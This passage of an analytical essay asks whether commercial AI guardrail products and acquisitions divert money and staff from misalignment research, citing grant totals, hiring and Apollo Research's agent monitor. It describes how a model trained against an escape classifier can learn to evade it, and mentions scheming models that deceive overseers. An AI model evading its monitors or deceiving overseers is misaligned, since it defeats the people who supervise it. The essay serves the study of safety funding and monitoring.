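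Anthropic needed a different version of the escape classifier for training. Suppose a model earns a reward for completing a task, and the classifier ends every attempt in which it detects an escape. Attempts with undetected escapes still earn the reward, so training can teach the model to evade the classifier. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid encouraging this, but does not explain how. The problem concerns both guardrail development and misalignment research, because a filter built without knowledge of misalignment could make a model more deceptive.

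### Grants for research

Foundations and governments regularly choose between research projects, so money they gave to guardrails could easily have gone to misalignment research instead. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025.

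These totals include more than misalignment research. The foundation's Technical AI Safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training programme MATS. That is less than half of the $351 million, and some of it may have funded work on other risks.

*AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. These are its five largest for 2026.

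| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Including the smaller funders, the expected 2026 total is about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Many of the figures are guesses. The Longview figure is based on the assumption that the second half of 2026 will match the first. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is also higher than the foundation's own, probably because the bulletin includes other kinds of AI grant. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives to another, and adding grantees' announcements to these totals would double-count more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*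 (2026), for example, reports commitments to one research organisation from several funders, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the easiest to misread because it covers more than misalignment research. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers defence against engineered pandemics, protection of critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Only the model safety area includes misalignment, and there is no published breakdown. The foundation's better-known commitment of $25 billion has no end date and also covers research on curing diseases.

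Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs the programme, writes that the company's early team expected the benefits of AI to depend mainly on solving alignment. He now considers alignment only one part of the problem. So at this foundation, misalignment research competes for funding mostly with biosecurity, cybersecurity and research on children. Guardrails could still receive some of the money, because OpenAI says model safety includes independent testing and industry standards as well as foundational research.

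Public money is scarcer. The Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. The UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put OpenAI's share of that at £5.6 million and mentioned a second round. But according to the project's page, a similar programme is now unlikely in 2026. The page gives no reason, so the change can't be attributed to guardrail spending.

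Public money for AI safety has gone to guardrails in at least one small case. The UK AI Security Institute, which leads the Alignment Project, gave Waibl and colleagues a grant for their comparison of filters. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to misalignment research, though the Institute's job includes misuse of AI as well as loss of control.

Coefficient Giving cites faster progress in AI, AI companies' growing revenue and the prospect of new donors as its reasons for giving more. These have little to do with filters. Its grants roughly doubled in 2025, when security companies were buying guardrail start-ups, and were on course to almost triple in 2026. It is hard to see why they would have grown even faster without the guardrail boom, though that is possible.

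### Money waiting for people

If donors already have more money than they can spend well, losing some of it to guardrails would do little damage. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* goes further, saying that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year.

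Its writer was recruiting grantmakers for Coefficient Giving and had good reason to stress the shortage, but other organisations report much the same. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), an appeal by Manifund, which lets selected individuals make grants on donors' behalf, says that funding is growing faster than the ability to allocate it. Manifund also has reason to stress the shortage, because it is promoting regranting as a remedy.

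In September 2026, another million dollars would probably have achieved less for misalignment research than another experienced person. Money is still useful, because Coefficient Giving expects to reject many proposals, including good ones, and some research uses a lot of computing power.

Much of the expected money doesn't exist yet. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). That figure covers donations to every cause and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

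Guardrails could therefore increase research funding indirectly. If filters make banks and other cautious firms more willing to use AI, AI developers will earn more revenue and their employees' shares will gain value, and some of those employees will become donors. The revenue also pays for more capable models. Someone who thinks misalignment research is already falling behind AI development could consider this a bad trade, even if donations rose.

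### Why the acquisition total proves little

Security companies spent about $2.55 billion over 18 months on the eight deals in Forrester's list, or $1.7 billion a year. That is nearly five times the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed in 2025, which makes displacement seem obvious if only the totals are compared.

The ratio changed considerably within a year. The three 2026 guardrail and agent-security deals with the largest known prices (those for Zenity, Fiddler AI and Dreadnode) total about $1.2 billion, while funders expected to give $1.8 billion. The first ratio doesn't prove displacement. By the same reasoning, the second would show that displacement had largely stopped, but nothing suggests that the buyers had changed their minds about research.

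A purchase price is also not comparable to a year's grants. When F5 buys Zenity, most of the money goes to the start-up's founders and investors, who can spend it as they like. The price reflects the profits F5 hopes to make over many years, while a research grant mostly pays for salaries and computing over a fixed period.

Annual revenue would be a fairer comparison. F5 is paying roughly 18 to 26 times the annual revenue it expects from Zenity. If the same multiple applied to Forrester's eight start-ups, their combined annual revenue would be about $100–140 million, at most two fifths of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. This estimate is rough because the start-ups differed and the buyers may have expected some to grow faster than others. It also leaves out the filters that cloud providers sell or give away.

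But even perfect figures for yearly spending would show only how large the two activities are, not whether one took money from the other.

### Who could do either job

People are a more serious constraint, because building a monitor for misaligned agents requires skills that people who have trained filters already have. They know how to find rare violations, write instructions for raters, choose a threshold and test the result against determined attackers.

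Anthropic's spring review shows how similar the problems can be. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the correct warnings as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use too long. An employee at the bank who reads thousands of flagged messages, most of them acceptable, could easily make the same mistake. Experience with false alarms in commercial filters would have been useful to Anthropic.

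Much other misalignment research needs different skills. The UK AI Security Institute says one of the Alignment Project's first grants is for economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Hardly any of these people would otherwise have worked on guardrail products.

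The number of AI safety researchers is uncertain. An informal count from September 2025 found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and another 500 in related work such as policy and advocacy. The compiler estimated staff numbers mostly from organisations' websites. An employee of one research centre said that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups. The count also includes a few people at Lakera and Virtue AI, which sell guardrails, so the total includes some of the work that is alleged to compete with safety research.

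The technical field thus roughly doubled in the three years when guardrails became a business. Guardrail firms could still have slowed its growth, and a loss of 20 very good people would hardly show up in such a rough count.

Developers' decisions can matter more than anything a guardrail start-up does. If all 150 of Anthropic's engineers spent three months on security, that was about 38 person-years of work, or around 6% of the counted technical field's yearly total.

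AI developers probably also compete more strongly for staff than guardrail sellers do. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it will pay well above the norm for charities and universities but can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer. The announcement does not mention guardrail sellers as rivals. Of the grant, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends partly on whether Resolution hires enough people.

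Grantmakers also hire researchers. Jake Mendel, now a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's technical team, was previously a research scientist at Apollo Research. His move may be good for research overall if he finds several strong projects that nobody else would have funded, but it illustrates that many employers want the same few people.

There is less evidence of movement between guardrail firms and misalignment research. Lakera's founders came from Google and Meta, but that doesn't show they would otherwise have studied misalignment. Moves in the other direction are just as hard to trace. CeSIA's researchers have spent time testing filters, but they also found that some models answer prompts they recognise as harmful, which is relevant to whether developers can control those models.

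### When research groups sell products

The boundary between the two kinds of organisation is becoming less clear. Apollo Research started in May 2023 with eight people and has grown to around forty, according to Manifund. It built early tests for scheming, in which an AI system deceives the people overseeing it. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). It planned to spend more on research and to set up a separate product team, whose first product would be a monitor for AI agents.

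The monitor, Watcher, is supposed to detect security problems and misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, exceeding the assigned task or undermining oversight. Apollo Research advertised for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, an engineer to work with customers and a product security engineer. Most people who apply for such jobs have probably never considered research on scheming, so hiring them needn't take researchers away from the field. The greater risk is that Apollo's managers and senior scientists may have to divide their time between the product and research.

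*The case for AGI safety products*, written by an Apollo employee, lists other businesses that combine the two. Goodfire makes tools for examining what happens inside a model, Irregular runs security-related evaluations of models, and Gray Swan simulates attacks on AI systems. All three have customers who will pay for work that charities might otherwise have to fund.

The best reply to the displacement argument is that product revenue can pay for more research. Suppose a research group launches a monitor and moves three researchers to the product team. If the profits pay for five new researchers, the group has two more than it started with. If the product fails, it has three fewer, at least until they return. Manifund estimates that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026. If so, investors funded at least some of its growth with money that would not have been available for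 grants.

Customers can also influence the questions researchers ask. A bank will pay to know whether its agent opened 4,000 records without a good reason, but it has much less interest in whether some future model could hide its goals throughout training. A group that depends on the bank's money may focus more on the first question even if its research budget grows. Apollo says it has adopted corporate rules to keep to its mission, but it has been a company for less than a year, which is too short to judge how well they work.

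### Methods that serve both purposes

Some of the techniques behind commercial filters also protect against much worse harms, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025. Anthropic writes a "constitution" of rules about which content to allow or block, mainly concerning chemical and biological weapons. Language models generate many examples under those rules, and Anthropic trains classifiers on those examples to check requests and answers. Alibaba built YuFeng-XGuard in a broadly similar way for ordinary commercial policies.

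Experience with filters is therefore useful for preventing the misuse of AI to build weapons. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that testing by two government institutes improved the security of its systems. These defences need skilled staff to maintain them, which would be harder if every classifier engineer moved to misalignment research. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, which led it to revise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

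Constitutional Classifiers, however, are built to stop people from misusing a model, on the assumption that the developer controls it. They are not misalignment research, so they could displace it just as the bank's filter could, perhaps more easily, since a developer employs people who can do both. The shared methods make the money better spent, but it may still have come from misalignment research.

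### Data that would settle the question

Quarterly staff numbers from AI developers would help most, with separate figures for filters, security, misalignment research and products. In an invented example, a developer moves staff to filters for three months without changing its total number of staff.

| Staff | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Misalignment research | 100 | 85 | 100 |
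| Products | 500 | 465 | 480 |

Of the 50 people who joined the filter team, 15 came from misalignment research, a temporary displacement of 30%. Research lost just under four person-years of work (15 people for a quarter of a year). Afterwards the filter team was still 20 people larger than before, and all 20 came from products. A press release about the 50 transfers would not show which teams people came from or how many stayed.

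Even these figures would need to be compared with the staffing expected without the change. If misalignment research had been about to grow from 100 people to 120, a return to 100 would still leave it 20 people short. Hiring plans from before the change would show this, as would records of research projects that managers postponed so that people could work on filters.

Researchers could survey employees of guardrail start-ups about the other job offers they had when they joined. If one in ten had turned down a post in misalignment research, guardrail firms would be competing seriously for the field's staff. Researchers could also track the employees who leave after a security company buys their start-up, since their next jobs would show whether misalignment research was a realistic alternative.

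Funders could publish how many good proposals they rejected for lack of money and how many for lack of time to assess them. They could also separately report their spending on misalignment, on misuse and on testing commercial filters. Even Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 can be more than $150 million or about $400 million, depending on which grants a reader counts.

Developers have little incentive to publish their staffing decisions, and they can relabel a filter team as an alignment team without reassigning anyone. Apollo recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees when they test models. Evaluators with that access could also check staffing figures against the work each team does.
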